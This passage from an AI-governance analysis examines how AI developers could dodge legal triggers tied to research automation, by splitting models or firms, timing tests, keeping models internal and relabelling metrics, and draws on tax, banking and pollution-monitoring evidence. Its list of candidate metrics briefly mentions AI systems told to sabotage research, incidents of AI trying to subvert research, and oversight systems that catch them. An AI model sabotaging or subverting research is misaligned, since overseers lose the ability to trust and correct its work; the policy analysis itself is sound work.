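If the law tests models one at a time, a developer can also avoid a trigger without involving another company, by splitting the work among its own models. It might use one model to write code, a second to design experiments and a third to interpret the results. Together they might be able to replace a researcher, even if none could alone. The federal bill on AI incident reporting refers to what "a model" has shown it can do, so the developer could truthfully say that no single model had shown that capability. Testing the models together, with the tools that connect them, would solve the problem.

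Splitting also matters because the American laws and bills first identify developers by whether the computing power used to train a model exceeds a threshold. A developer that stays below the threshold would escape any automation duty attached to it. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) examines four ways to make a model more capable while staying below such a threshold. Its estimates are rough because they come mostly from experiments designed for other purposes.

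| Technique | What it can achieve | Treatment in the FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning: training an existing model further | New general abilities, once the extra training exceeds about 15% of the original | Counted |
| Model reuse, such as distillation: training a new model with the help of an older one | Similar ability with up to 10 times less training | No adjustment for the saving |
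| Expansion: adding untrained parts to a trained model | Similar ability with 20% to 76% less training | Probably counted as a modification, with no adjustment for the saving |
| Inference: using more computing power to answer each request | Similar ability with about 100 times less training, for 100 to 1,000 times more computing per request | Not counted |

The 15% figure comes from earlier research on how a model's prediction error falls as the computing used to train it grows. Measured errors varied by about 1%, so Pistillo and Villalobos looked for a 2% improvement to be confident that it was real. The error is roughly proportional to computing raised to the power −0.15, so reducing it by 2% requires 0.98^(−1/0.15), or about 1.144, times as much computing. They rounded the extra 14.4% up to 15% and proposed ignoring any fine-tuning below that level, so that regulators wouldn't have to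 track thousands of small adjustments.

New York and the FRONTIER Act count all the computing power used to train a model, including fine-tuning. If a developer trains a model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations and fine-tunes it with another 2 × 10²⁵, the total of 1.1 × 10²⁶ is over the threshold. Two companies might still avoid New York's law by dividing the work. Suppose one trains a model with 8 × 10²⁵ operations and another fine-tunes it with 4 × 10²⁵. The finished model is over the threshold, but New York's definition of a frontier developer is based on the computing power "the person has used". Arguably neither company has used enough to qualify, unless officials can show that the two acted in concert. California's SB 53 covers anyone who "initiated the training" of a frontier model, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), so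 a developer probably can't avoid the law by paying a contractor to do the training.

Distillation is harder to deal with. Pistillo and Villalobos describe an "incognito" teacher, a powerful model that a developer never releases but uses to train a smaller student model for sale. They worry that the student will reach the public without the usual checks. For research automation, the teacher is the greater concern, because it could be doing the developer's research while outsiders see only the student. Under all three American texts, a developer is covered once it trains the teacher, even if it never releases that model. The FRONTIER Act would also require large developers to send the government regular summaries of the risks from internal use. But the reports due at release would not cover a student below the threshold.

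Pistillo and Villalobos propose covering a distilled model whenever its teacher model exceeds the threshold, or else dividing the threshold by ten for distilled models. New York's original act, as Mondaq describes it, covered some smaller models of similar ability if their computing costs exceeded $5 million, but the amended text has no such clause.

Extra computing at inference may be the technique that matters most for automated research. Pistillo and Villalobos thought developers might seldom use it to avoid a threshold, because it makes every request more expensive. The expense is a good reason to doubt that a company would do this for a product with hundreds of millions of users, but a much weaker one when the only users are the company's own research agents, since one useful discovery could pay for a lot of computing.

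None of the four techniques directly changes the share of research that AI does. If AI did 600 of 1,000 units of research, its share is 60% however the developer trained it. A legislator could therefore avoid these loopholes by applying an automation trigger to any company with substantial AI research, whatever the size of its largest training run. Computing power would still be useful as a first filter, which is how *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* recommends using it.

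### Evidence that firms split

Japan provides evidence that companies will split themselves up to stay under a threshold. When Japan introduced a 3% value-added tax in 1989, it let any company with sales below 500 million yen use a simplified method. Most of these companies could pay tax as if the value they added was 20% of their sales, even if it was really much higher.

A company with sales of 900 million yen and value added equal to 40% of sales would owe 3% of 360 million, or 10.8 million yen, under the ordinary rules. If it split into two companies with sales of 450 million yen each, both would qualify for the simplified method and together owe 5.4 million. The split would save 5.4 million yen a year, or roughly $40,000 at the time.

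*The Response of Firms to Eligibility Thresholds* (Kazuki Onji, 2009) compared the sizes of Japanese corporations before and after the tax began, and found that they clustered just below 500 million yen afterwards. Onji attributed this to larger firms separately incorporating parts of their business. Firms had a clear incentive to do so, but clustering alone can't prove that they did, because some may have held back sales or under-reported them. A retailer can put two shops in separate companies without much disruption, but AI developers would find splitting harder because the parts of a research project depend on one another every day.

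American merger law shows how activity below a reporting threshold can escape scrutiny. Companies must notify the government of large mergers before completing them. In 2001 the United States raised the minimum deal size for notification to $50 million, and notifications fell by about 70%. *Stealth Consolidation* (Wollmann, 2019) compares deals that had just become exempt with deals that still required notification. The authorities could still challenge the newly exempt deals, but investigations of them fell almost to zero, and mergers between competitors in that group rose sharply.

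Wollmann found that companies make more of the deals that a notification threshold exempts. *Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition*, by John Kepler, Vic Naiker and Christopher Stewart (2023), presents evidence that companies also reshape deals to fit under the threshold. There were about 40% more deals than expected just below it, and these deals tended to have terms that gave the parties more room to assign a low value. Wollmann's finding suggests that an AI regulator needs to hear about research at small affiliates and contractors, even if these have no other duties.

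### The European ban on splitting

The European Union's Digital Markets Act has a rule against this behaviour. The Act imposes duties on "gatekeepers", very large companies whose services connect businesses with consumers. A service is presumed to qualify if, among other criteria, it has at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. Article 13 forbids a company to "segment, divide, subdivide, fragment or split" its services to circumvent the thresholds, whether by contractual, commercial, technical or other means. If the European Commission suspects splitting, it can demand any information it needs to investigate. It can also designate the company as a gatekeeper anyway, though this discretion raises its own issues.

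No published decision appears to have applied the ban on splitting. In the best-known case of a service dropping below the thresholds, Meta made a real change by removing business users from Facebook Marketplace. The Commission found that fewer than 10,000 remained in 2024. It took Marketplace off the list in April 2025, the first such removal, according to the European Commission's *Annual report on the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026). A threshold based on business users arguably encourages this kind of change.

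Apple's dispute with the European Commission is closer to the problem of splitting models. The Commission treated the App Store as one service, but Apple argued that it runs separate stores for its different devices. The case was still before the EU's General Court in May 2026. An AI developer could similarly argue that versions of a model for coding, experiment design and analysis are three models, even if they share most of their training.

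A similar ban for AI could forbid developers to divide research, computing power or models to avoid a trigger. The purpose would be hard to prove, because a company can nearly always find a business reason for a spin-out, such as attracting investors or giving staff their own shares. *The Digital Markets Act and the Whack-A-Mole Challenge* (Franck and Peitz, 2023) compares circumvention to the fairground game in which a new mole pops up whenever a player hits one. A rule that counts the work wherever it happens would need no proof of motive, so a ban is probably best kept for arrangements that the counting rule misses.

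### Regulating the company instead of the model

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan propose making the company the main unit of regulation. The law would identify large developers by a measure such as total spending on AI research and development, then regulate their overall conduct. They argue that training computation is becoming a poor guide to what a model can do, partly because models also gain capability from inference. They also point out that many risks depend on how a developer behaves as a whole, including its security and its use of unreleased models.

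This suits research automation because automation is a property of an organisation. A company couldn't avoid the trigger by dividing abilities among three models, or by keeping a teacher model secret and releasing the student model. It would also remove the mismatch in Anthropic's policy between findings about the company and findings about a single model.

But a company-level rule makes the boundary of the company more important, because once splitting work across models no longer helps, the main way left for a developer to reduce its figure is to move research to a spin-out or contractor. Spending is also an imperfect way to identify automated developers. If AI agents become much cheaper than the researchers they replace, a small company could do a large amount of automated research on a modest budget. The cost of computing has so far kept leading developers' budgets very high, but a rule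 meant to last would need a second way to cover companies, perhaps based on how much automated research they do.

### Ordinary outsourcing

AI developers had many reasons to use outside companies before anyone proposed an automation trigger. They buy labelled data, rent data centres and hire specialists to test their models. A trigger that counted everything their suppliers do would be unworkable. A chip designer may use AI heavily in its own research. The developer benefits from the better chips, but the chip designer's work isn't part of the developer's research.

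A workable rule could count outside research if the developer sets the questions or has exclusive rights to the results. The contractor in the first example meets both conditions, so its 400 units would go back into the developer's figure, returning it to 60%. The independent startup that rents computing power meets neither, unless the developer has an option to buy the company or its discoveries. Some developers would give up exclusive rights to lower their figure, but the risk of strengthening their rivals would be a substantial drawback.

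In borderline cases, the history of an arrangement can help a regulator distinguish ordinary outsourcing from avoidance. A contractor that did similar work before the law existed, serves several clients and uses its own models is probably an ordinary supplier. Avoidance is more likely if the contractor is new, has one client, employs that client's former staff and signed its contract as the client's automated share approached 50%. To check this, the regulator would need developers to list their larger outside research contracts, including those they believe fall outside the count.

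The FRONTIER Act would give developers a reason to keep the work in-house. Making a frontier model available to a third party counts as deploying it, which requires a public report. The Act makes an exception if the main purpose is to develop or evaluate "such model", but using a model to build its successor doesn't clearly qualify. A developer that gave a contractor an unreleased model for automated research might therefore have to disclose the model publicly, but it could use the same model internally without publishing that report.

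The exception for evaluation is worth copying in an automation trigger. Outside safety testers may use AI for much of their work, and the developer often sets some of the questions. If the testers' automated work counted towards the developer's figure, one close to the threshold would have a reason to commission less testing.

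## Timing tests, deployments and disclosures

A developer can often reschedule its automated research even if it can't move the work to another company. It can also postpone a test whose result would bring obligations, avoid investigating an awkward question, keep a strong model inside the company, or publish a finding after the decision it should have informed. As Slemrod's ordering predicts, a developer would probably try moves like these first.

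### The measured week

Suppose a law applies once automated research uses 25% of a developer's computing power, and the regulator measures this only in the last week of each 13-week quarter. If automated research uses 30% in each of the first 12 weeks and 10% in the last, the law doesn't apply. It would apply if the regulator used the quarter's average, which is (12 × 30 + 10)/13, or about 28.5%.

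The dip need not slow the developer much. It can use the week to serve more customers or run a large training job that its staff planned, then start the postponed experiments the following Monday. Even if it never made up the lost work, it would lose only about 5% of the quarter's automated research. To bring the average below 25%, it would need four weeks at 10%, which would cut the quarter's automated research by about a fifth.

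### Banks at the end of the year

Little public evidence exists on whether AI developers time their activity in this way, but there is a good deal on banks. Regulators make the largest international banks hold extra capital, a cushion against losses, and set the amount by a score based on 13 indicators. Banks report most indicators at their values on the last day of the financial year. Under the international rules, a bank that scores 229 must hold extra capital equal to 1% of its risk-weighted assets, and one that scores 230 must hold 1.5%. For a bank with €1 trillion of such assets, the one-point difference adds €5 billion to the capital it must hold.

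*Banks’ window-dressing of the G-SIB framework* (Naylor, Corrias and Welz, 2024) uses quarterly figures from 70 large banks between 2010 and 2022 to compare banks close to a score threshold with banks further away. The two groups behaved much alike until the extra capital requirement began to take effect in 2016. After that, the banks close to a threshold made much larger year-end cuts in their over-the-counter derivatives, contracts agreed privately rather than on an exchange. Naylor and colleagues attribute roughly €30 trillion of the total year-end fall to the rules, which is about half of the fall and 5% of the world total. This is the contracts’ face value, which is far more than the money at risk, and banks can reduce it by cancelling contracts that offset one another. The results for repos, a form of short-term borrowing against securities, were weaker.

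The regulators wanted a lasting reduction, but Pliszka and Schlam found in *Do G-SIBs engage in window-dressing behavior?* that the banks subject to the rules cut certain exposures about twice as much as other large banks at year-end, and then rebuilt them about twice as strongly early in the new year.

The eight American banks that face the requirement dispute this, and the Financial Services Forum's *GSIB Scores and Window Dressing* presents their case. It compares their total scores in the third and fourth quarters of 2018 to 2023 with those of 29 other banks and finds rises and falls in both groups. It suggests that tax planning, accounting and contract renewals could explain the falls.

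Those seasonal habits can't easily explain why the cuts were largest among banks just below a threshold, or why the difference appeared only after the rules took effect. Such cuts can also be hard to spot in a total score. Derivatives make up 6.67% of the international score, so a bank with the same share of world activity in every indicator would lower its score by about 0.7% if it cut its derivatives by 10%. That would take a score of 231 to just under 230, but the drop would barely show on a chart of quarterly changes. The Forum's explanations may still account for much of the other half of the fall.

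Averaging seems to help. Two of the American indicators were already averages, and Berry, Khan and Rezende predicted in *How Do Global Systemically Important Banks* that banks would manage these less at year-end. Their results supported this. In March 2026 the Federal Reserve proposed using averages for most of the remaining indicators. Banks would average daily values for items that they can adjust quickly and mostly track already, such as derivatives, and monthly values for items that are slow to compile or hard to manipulate. An AI regulator could make the same distinction. A developer's systems record what its chips are doing, so averaging daily values of computing use should be easy, but surveying the research staff every day would be burdensome.

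### One day in six

Government officials also respond to measurement dates. American counties must keep particle pollution below national limits, but many monitoring sites take samples only every sixth day, on dates that the Environmental Protection Agency publishes in advance. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite readings from 2001 to 2013 to compare monitored and unmonitored days around 1,193 of these sites. Particle pollution was 1.6% lower on monitored days, a difference about as large as that between weekdays and weekends.

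The gap was much larger than that average, at more than 7%, when a county's pollution in the previous month had been above the annual limit, and it disappeared when pollution was far below the limit. Zou found no gap around sites that took samples every day, or around monitors that followed the six-day schedule but measured pollutants with no legal limit. When a site closed, its gap disappeared because pollution rose on the former monitoring days and barely changed on the others. People had apparently been reducing pollution on monitored days without shifting it to other days.

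Local governments, which face penalties if a county exceeds the limits, were probably part of the explanation. On monitored days, they were 10% more likely to issue public warnings urging people to drive less and save energy. That increase accounts for only about 100 of the 6,232 warnings in the data, so it can't be the full explanation.

At sites sampled every third day, the gap was under 0.3% and statistically indistinguishable from zero, although Zou saw signs of a response at some isolated sites. More frequent measurement may remove most of the problem. An AI regulator that announced one measured week a quarter would give developers far more opportunity to avoid measurement than the counties had.

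### Tests that come late or never

Another way to avoid a bad reading is to skip the measurement. In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou found that a monitor in Jersey City took samples 33% less often on days with a pollution alert. They tested more than 1,300 monitors nationwide and found clusters with a similar pattern in 14 metropolitan areas.

A developer can also schedule its tests to delay a legal trigger. Suppose a law requires a test every six months and sets the threshold at a score of 50, and the developer's best model improves by two points a month. The model scores 49 in the January test and reaches 50 two weeks later. By the next test, in July, it scores 61. The developer has then had a model above the threshold for five and a half months without breaking any rule.

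A law could instead require a new test whenever a model changes materially, but someone has to decide what is material. Ten updates that each improve performance by 4% together improve it by 48%, and a developer could call every one of them minor. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, find this weakness in European, Californian and New York rules, which largely leave the judgement to the company. Comparing each version with the last one tested, rather than the one just before it, would catch the accumulated gain.

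### Clocks that start with knowledge

Reporting deadlines often run from the moment a company discovers something. A short deadline then achieves little if the company can postpone the discovery.

The U.S. House of Representatives bill on AI incident reporting requires a developer to report an event within seven days of when it "knows, or reasonably believes" that a reportable event has occurred. Suppose a model completes an entire research project unaided on 1 March, engineers finish analysing the logs on 1 April, and a committee accepts their conclusion on 1 May. The bill doesn't define whose knowledge counts as the developer's, so the report could be due on 8 March, 8 April or 8 May.

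The bill makes it harder for a developer to justify waiting until it has all the facts. The Secretary of Commerce must allow for reports with incomplete facts, which the developer must supplement as it learns more. Each report must also give the date or approximate period of discovery, which an investigator could check against internal messages. But a developer that never analyses the logs has no discovery to report, so it can benefit from not looking, as it can under the bill's condition about serious implications.

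California's SB 53, in the text published by CounselStack, gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident after "discovering" it, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The FRONTIER Act allows 72 hours from when a developer "learns facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that such an incident has occurred. That wording is harder to exploit, because if the logs of 1 March contained sufficient facts, the 72-hour period would start once engineers had read them, even if no committee had met. Both laws' deadlines cover incidents such as model theft or loss of control over a model, so an automation trigger would need its own deadline. It would also need compulsory tests, because even the stricter wording doesn't cover facts that the developer never gathered.

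### How far to look back

The FRONTIER Act's size tests use a look-back period, the past period over which a rule adds up or averages a quantity. Under the U.S. House of Representatives text, the 36-month calculation is repeated on the first day of every month, which largely defeats the banks' manoeuvre. A developer that moves $500 million of spending from late March to early April lowers its total on 1 April, but the 1 May total includes that spending.

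A developer that crosses the limits for the top tier on 2 March doesn't qualify until 1 April. After the law's initial transition, it would then have 90 days, until 30 June, to hire a licensed outside assessor, whose first report might take another six months. The government could therefore wait almost ten months for an independent assessment. Companies need time to prepare, but a developer that anticipates the date can schedule its riskiest work for the months before the assessment.

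A 36-month total suits spending, but a 36-month average would be a poor measure of automation. The table assumes a 25% threshold and, except in the first row, a calculation repeated every week.

| Measurement | Weeks at 10% needed to stay below 25%, if the other weeks are at 30% | Weeks until a sudden jump from 10% to 60% passes 25% |
|---|---|---|
| One known week each quarter | 1 | Up to 13 |
| Average of the past 13 weeks | 4 | 4 |
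| Average of the past 52 weeks | 14 | 16 |
| Average of the past 36 months | 40 | 47 |

Under any of the averages, the developer has to hold back just over a quarter of the time. Lengthening the averaging period from 13 weeks to 36 months therefore adds almost no protection against avoidance, and it delays the response to a sudden acceleration by most of a year.

Repeating the calculation every week also matters. Suppose automated research normally uses 15% of computing but rises to 45% for six weeks, three on each side of the end of a quarter. Both quarters average 21.9%, while the 13 weeks around the burst average 28.8%. Only a rolling calculation would show the higher figure.

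### Models that stay inside the company

If obligations begin at release, a developer can postpone them by using a model only internally. Pistillo (2025) notes in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before its release. At the ninefold yearly progress in Anthropic's illustration, six months brings a threefold gain, or a ninefold gain if progress is twice as fast. A developer could let a model help build its successor, then release the older model with all the required paperwork while using the successor for research.

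It is unclear whether the European Union's AI Act would prevent this. Pistillo argues that the Act covers a system that a company puts into service for its own use in the EU, unless the company developed and deployed it solely for scientific research. Kwon and Casper think that speeding up commercial model development shouldn't qualify for that exception, but a developer would have a strong incentive to argue that it does. In any case, the most detailed reports under the EU's accompanying code of practice are due only when a model goes on the market.

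SB 53 goes further but treats internal use more lightly than release. A company "deploys" a model only when it makes the model available to someone else, so the public report on a new model can wait until then. Large developers nevertheless have several duties concerning internal use:

- Their published safety frameworks must explain how they assess and manage catastrophic risks from it.
- They must review their assessments before deciding to release a model or "use it extensively internally".
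- They must send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of their assessments every quarter.
- Their incident reports must state whether internal use was involved.

The law doesn't define "extensively". A developer could run a tenth of its research agents on a new model and call this a pilot, even if that meant thousands of agents. The quarterly summaries prevent a developer from staying silent about internal risks until release, but they contain conclusions without the test data behind them. Kwon and Casper point out that a model assessed in January could change every day in February and be considerably more capable by March.

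The FRONTIER Act's framework requirement omits the word "extensively", so a large developer would have to describe how it uses its risk assessments to decide whether to use a model internally at all. Its summaries of internal risks would be due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the Under Secretary accepted.

Even so, internal use has no obvious first day. A half-trained model can check data or fix bugs, and people may come to rely on it gradually. Kwon and Casper suggest tying duties to what the system does, such as work the company relies on, or to how much computing the company has used to run it. A computing threshold would be easier to verify, though it wouldn't track risk very closely. It would also have to count related versions together, or a developer could switch to a slightly different version each time it approached the threshold.

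### Reports that follow the decision

Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months under its own policy. Each report describes the company's position on a date Anthropic chooses, no more than 30 days before publication. Anthropic can also choose when to publish within a three-month window, and that choice determines which models the report must cover.

Suppose Anthropic starts using a new model internally the day after a report's chosen date. The report appears 30 days later, and the next may follow six months after that, so the public could wait seven months for a report that covers the model. The policy shortens this to 30 days if Anthropic determines that the model could pose significantly greater risks than those it has publicly analysed. Like the seven days in the incident reporting bill, the 30 days start when the company itself reaches a conclusion.

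The next risk report must also review decisions to use such models internally and discuss whether they still look reasonable. That gives the company a reason to decide carefully, but the model may have been doing research for months before the report is written. Outside review also comes late, since the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve a report before it goes to the board, and outside reviewers receive it within a week of the board receiving it. They then have 30 days to comment, and Anthropic says it will try to have them finish before the board's own review.

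A law could require developers to file a dated assessment with the regulator before they begin using a model for research. Delaying the public report would then do much less harm.

### Good reasons to wait

Some delays improve the result, because a developer may need time to finish a scaffold or, as Anthropic did, to rerun tests after finding a bug. Developers would also have a reason to run fewer exploratory tests if they had to publish every first result.

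False alarms are also a problem. Suppose developers run a quick test on 100 versions of their models in a year, and four versions actually meet the threshold. If the test identifies all four but also wrongly flags 10% of the others, there will be about 14 alarms, about ten of them false. A law that halted automated research for a month after every alarm would therefore impose about ten needless halts. Allowing a few weeks for a more careful test would avoid most of these, but it would also delay the four justified halts by a few weeks. Developers could still notify the regulator of the first result immediately, since a notice disrupts research far less than a halt.

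Security can justify keeping a result from the public, because news of an exceptional unreleased model might attract thieves, but it is a weaker reason for keeping the result from the government. The FRONTIER Act lets a developer postpone its public report on a model that it supplies confidentially for security reasons, but only if the Under Secretary has the report by the time the developer supplies the model.

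Outsiders can get some evidence of a developer's motives from how it uses a model while a test is unfinished. If a developer says it needs another month to finish the test, it could limit the model's role in research until then. If it instead runs thousands of copies on its most important projects during that month, its case for delay is much weaker.

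## Which automation metrics are hardest to manipulate

Rolling averages and early filing make a trigger harder to dodge, but they can't rescue a quantity that a developer can change at will. A metric that is going to carry legal duties should have four properties:

- It tracks what the rule is for, which is either how much of the research AI does or how fast the research goes.
- Lowering it costs the developer real research.
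- It comes from records that the developer already keeps for another purpose, such as payroll, tax or billing.
- Outsiders can see at least part of it.

In the earlier model, a metric has a high *k* if a developer must give up real research to lower it. Metrics taken from existing records are also harder to manipulate, because a false figure in those records can cause problems for the developer elsewhere. This is why French firms' payroll declarations were more reliable than their tax forms.

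### The 14 candidates

The 14 metrics proposed by Chan and colleagues fall into four groups:

- **Experiments:** AI scores on research tasks; comparisons of AI, people and mixed teams on the same tasks; how often oversight systems catch an AI that testers have told to sabotage research; tests for misaligned behaviour; and the yearly fall in the computing needed to reach a given level of performance.
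- **Surveys:** staff views on how much AI helps them, and AI's part in major decisions.
- **Operations:** how researchers spend their time, defects in AI-generated work, and incidents in which AI tried to subvert research.
- **Organisation:** the number of researchers and the spread of their performance, the distribution of computing, the capital share, and lists of what AI systems may do without approval.

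Chan and colleagues meant these metrics to inform companies and governments, and several measure oversight rather than automation. A count of sabotage attempts, for example, would make a bad trigger because a developer could lower it by looking less hard for them. Eight metrics could plausibly serve as triggers: capability tests, staff surveys, researcher time, headcount, distribution of computing, capital share, permission lists and AI's role in major decisions. Computing efficiency measures the results of research, so it belongs with the outcome measures discussed later.

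### Four ways a metric fails

Goodhart's law covers several different problems. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant, in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018), separate four of them.

A *regressional* failure happens because a metric reflects other things besides the one that matters, so its highest values are partly due to those other things. A threshold on computing costs would catch some companies because they run many research agents and others because they bought a lot of chips.

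In an *extremal* failure, a relationship that holds in the normal range stops holding outside it. More hours spent supervising AI may indicate more automation today, but they won't when the AI no longer needs supervision.

A *causal* failure occurs when someone changes a metric without changing what it is meant to measure. If a developer doubles its researchers' salaries, computing becomes a smaller share of its budget, but AI still does the same share of the research.

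An *adversarial* failure requires someone whose aims differ from the regulator's, such as a developer that records its research chips under the product division to stay below a threshold. Audits can help with this but not with a regressional failure, because the auditor would find every figure correct.

### Capability tests and staff surveys

A capability test gives a model research tasks, such as reproducing a published paper or picking the more promising of two ideas, and scores the results. If the testers know how long the tasks take people, they can also calculate a time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model completes at a given success rate, such as 50% or 80%. A developer can easily lower the score by testing the model with a worse scaffold or a smaller computing budget than its engineers use.

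Factors other than manipulation also affect scores. Scores rise if the test questions leak into the training data, and they stop rising once models reach the maximum. METR (2026) noted in July that a few good tests measure how well AI can improve training algorithms, but that most have no human baseline, or one that covers only 8 or 40 hours of work. It also thought the test problems were often unlike those at leading companies. But tests give early warning, whereas most of the other metrics record automation that has already happened.

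Chan and colleagues suggest staff survey questions about the percentage speed-up from AI, the hours it saves each week, and whether it could replace a newly hired junior researcher. Anthropic's February survey showed that the wording and the choice of respondents can lower the result, and a developer could change either without doing less research.

Even an honest survey can show less automation as AI takes over more work. Suppose AI saves a researcher 15 hours a week on cleaning data. A year later, the researcher no longer thinks of cleaning data as part of the job and reports no hours saved on it. People also expect more of their tools as they get used to them, so they may rate the same help lower. METR notes that the people who ran two such surveys, including Anthropic's in April, urged caution about the results.

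### Researcher time and headcount

Software could record how researchers spend their time by classifying what is on their screens. The company would then report the mean and median share of time spent on each activity. A trigger could apply once researchers spent more than a certain share of their time prompting AI and reviewing its work.

If 40 of 100 researchers direct agents all day and the other 60 never do, the mean share of time spent directing agents is 40%, but the median is zero. A developer that reported medians could lower its figure by giving agents to only a minority of its staff, and might lose very little by doing so. It could also record time spent fixing an agent's code as "debugging" rather than "reviewing AI output". Researchers' use of time also changes for reasons other than automation, such as new company priorities, and time-tracking software doesn't record thinking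 done away from a computer.

The extremal failure is more serious. An agent that works overnight without supervision takes up nobody's time, so the measured share can fall as AI becomes more independent.

Headcount is much better documented. Companies already know how many researchers they employ, in which teams and at what salaries, and outsiders can estimate the total from LinkedIn profiles. Since automation should eventually reduce the number of researchers a company needs, a trigger based on headcount would have to activate when it falls.

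Suppose a law applies once a developer's research staff has fallen by 20%. A developer with 1,000 researchers wants to keep only 700, but it retains 801 to avoid the trigger. If each costs $1 million a year, the extra 101 cost $101 million, about a quarter of the $400 million in obligations from the earlier example, and the developer loses no research. It could avoid even that expense by listing product engineers as researchers. Chan and colleagues would exclude people who build products on top of existing models, but many engineers do both research and product work.

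Headcount is also a poor measure of automation. It depends on funding, the job market and strategy, and it may rise for years before it falls. When AI does most tasks but people are still the bottleneck in the rest, each additional person can be worth more than before, so an increasingly automated company has a reason to hire.

### Where the computing goes

The distribution of computing power shows how much a company uses for each stage of training, for evaluation, for experiments, for running its own agents, and for serving customers. A growing share used to run the company's own agents could indicate automation.

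Suppose a developer uses 1,000 units of computing, of which 450 serve customers, 300 go to training and 250 (25%) run research agents. Actually cutting the agents' computing would reduce the research they do, but relabelling it would be easy. In reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives feedback, the model generates huge numbers of attempts, so the developer might log some of its agents' work as practice data for the next model. Relabelling 60 units this way would lower the agents' reported share to 19%.

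The share can also fall without any relabelling, even if AI does as much research as before. If customers use another 250 units, it drops to 250/1,250, or 20%. If the developer instead makes its agents twice as efficient, they need only 125 units for the same research, and the share drops to 125/875, or 14%.

Another weakness is that an agent may need only a few chips to plan an experiment that then runs on thousands. The computing used to run it counts as experimentation, not as the agent's own computing. IFP recommends that companies publish the ratio of computing used for AI-designed experiments to computing used for human-designed ones, which would fill this gap. A regulator would have to decide whether an experiment counts as AI-designed if an agent proposed it and a person adjusted it slightly.

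Developers track their computing closely because it is expensive and must be reserved months ahead for large training runs. Outsiders can estimate broad totals from spending, but not the detail. Chan and colleagues rate data on computing use as highly sensitive because it reveals a company's resources and how productively the company uses them.

### Capital share

The capital share is spending on computing as a percentage of all spending on research and development:

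capital share = (computing costs for research ÷ total research costs) × 100

As AI takes over work from people, spending should shift from salaries to computing. A developer that spends $8 billion on research computing and $2 billion on research labour and other costs has a capital share of 80%. If it books $2 billion of that computing as product spending, the share falls to 6/8, or 75%. The developer can do this without changing its research or the chips it uses, so the only drawbacks are some paperwork and the risk of being caught.

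The manoeuvre gets harder the further the figure has to fall. To reach 50%, the developer would have to rebook $6 billion of its $8 billion, which an auditor would very likely notice. Tax rules can also discourage it, because a company that moves costs out of research may lose research tax credits. Existing tax definitions should also make companies easier to compare.

The developer could instead increase the staff pay it counts in the ratio, for example by including shares given to staff. If the $2 billion left out another $2 billion of share awards, including them would lower the capital share from 80% to 67% (8/12), so the law would need to specify how to value them.

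The bigger problem is that the ratio can rise almost as much from extra spending on chips as from automation. The chips for a training run cost the same whether people or agents designed it. If the developer adds a $5 billion run and hires nobody, its capital share rises from 80% to 87% (13/15) without any automation. If it instead skips the run and replaces $1 billion of staff with agents that cost $100 million to operate, the share rises to 89% (8.1/9.1).

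The capital share also depends on prices. If the price of computing halved, the original 80% would fall to 67%, and a developer could drop below a 75% threshold while its agents did as much work as before. Chan and colleagues suggest looking at how computing is distributed alongside the capital share, to separate training from running agents.

### Permissions and major decisions

A permission list records which actions AI systems may take, such as changing production code or starting a training run, and how much human approval each one needs. A trigger could apply as soon as AI was allowed to start large training runs without human approval. The easiest way to avoid it would be to formally require approval but grant exceptions freely. A developer could also let agents start any run below a certain size, then have them split large projects into many small runs.

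Enforcing the list properly would slow the research down. Developers already have technical controls that determine what each agent can access, and an examiner could compare those controls with the written list. If an agent holds credentials that let it start a run without human sign-off, the approval requirement is not being enforced. Even an accurate list shows only what AI is allowed to do, and a company might give its agents wide permissions that they rarely use.

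AI's role in major decisions more directly measures whether people still choose the direction of research. Each time the company launches a large training run, divides computing between teams or releases a model, those responsible would fill out a short questionnaire. They would record whether AI generated the options, supplied the analysis, drafted the memo or made a recommendation that they adopted without much change. They would also rate how crucial AI's contribution was and describe any oversight.

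This metric is probably the easiest of the eight to understate. A manager can ask a model for advice, rewrite its answer and tick "analysis" instead of "recommendation" on the questionnaire. The company also decides which decisions count as major. Building the questionnaire into existing sign-off procedures would at least record when each answer was given, and an examiner could compare a few answers with drafts and agent logs from the same week.

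### How the eight compare

Nobody has tried these metrics under a legal trigger. The columns marked with an asterisk are inferences from how each metric works, while the ratings for ease of collection come from Chan and colleagues.

| Metric | Ease of collection | Research lost by lowering it* | Existing records and outside view* | Main failure* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability tests | High | Almost none | Outsiders can test released models | Adversarial |
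| Staff surveys | High | None | None | Adversarial |
| Researcher time | Moderate | Little | None yet | Extremal |
| Headcount | Moderate to high | None, but costs salaries | Payroll; online profiles | Extremal and causal |
| Distribution of computing | Moderate to high | A lot if the cut is real, none if it is relabelling | Scheduling and billing records; rough public totals | Adversarial |
| Capital share | High | None if costs are rebooked | Accounts and tax returns | Regressional |
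| Permission lists | Moderate to high | Some, if enforced | Access controls; little public | Adversarial |
| AI in major decisions | Low to moderate | None | Sign-off records | Adversarial |

None of the metrics has all four properties. The distribution of computing comes closest, if someone other than the developer can check the labels. Capital share has records at least as good, and large changes to it are hard to hide, but it is a poor guide to automation on its own. The surveys rank last for this purpose, although they may be among the most informative when nothing depends on the answers.

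### What automatic recording changed in China

China's pollution monitors offer some evidence of how much the recording method can matter. Local officials had an incentive to report clean air because the central government judged them partly on air quality. In the early 2010s, the government began replacing manual reporting with automatic stations that sent readings straight to the central authorities.

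*Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Michael Greenstone, Guojun He and colleagues, 2022) compared the pollution reported by 654 stations just before and after each city switched to automatic monitoring. Reported concentrations of PM10, a class of fine particles, jumped by 35% and stayed higher. Satellite data showed no matching jump in actual pollution. If the automatic readings were right, the earlier figures had been about a quarter too low (1 − 1/1.35). People also searched online more often for face masks and air filters after the switch, which suggests that the old figures had misled them about the danger.

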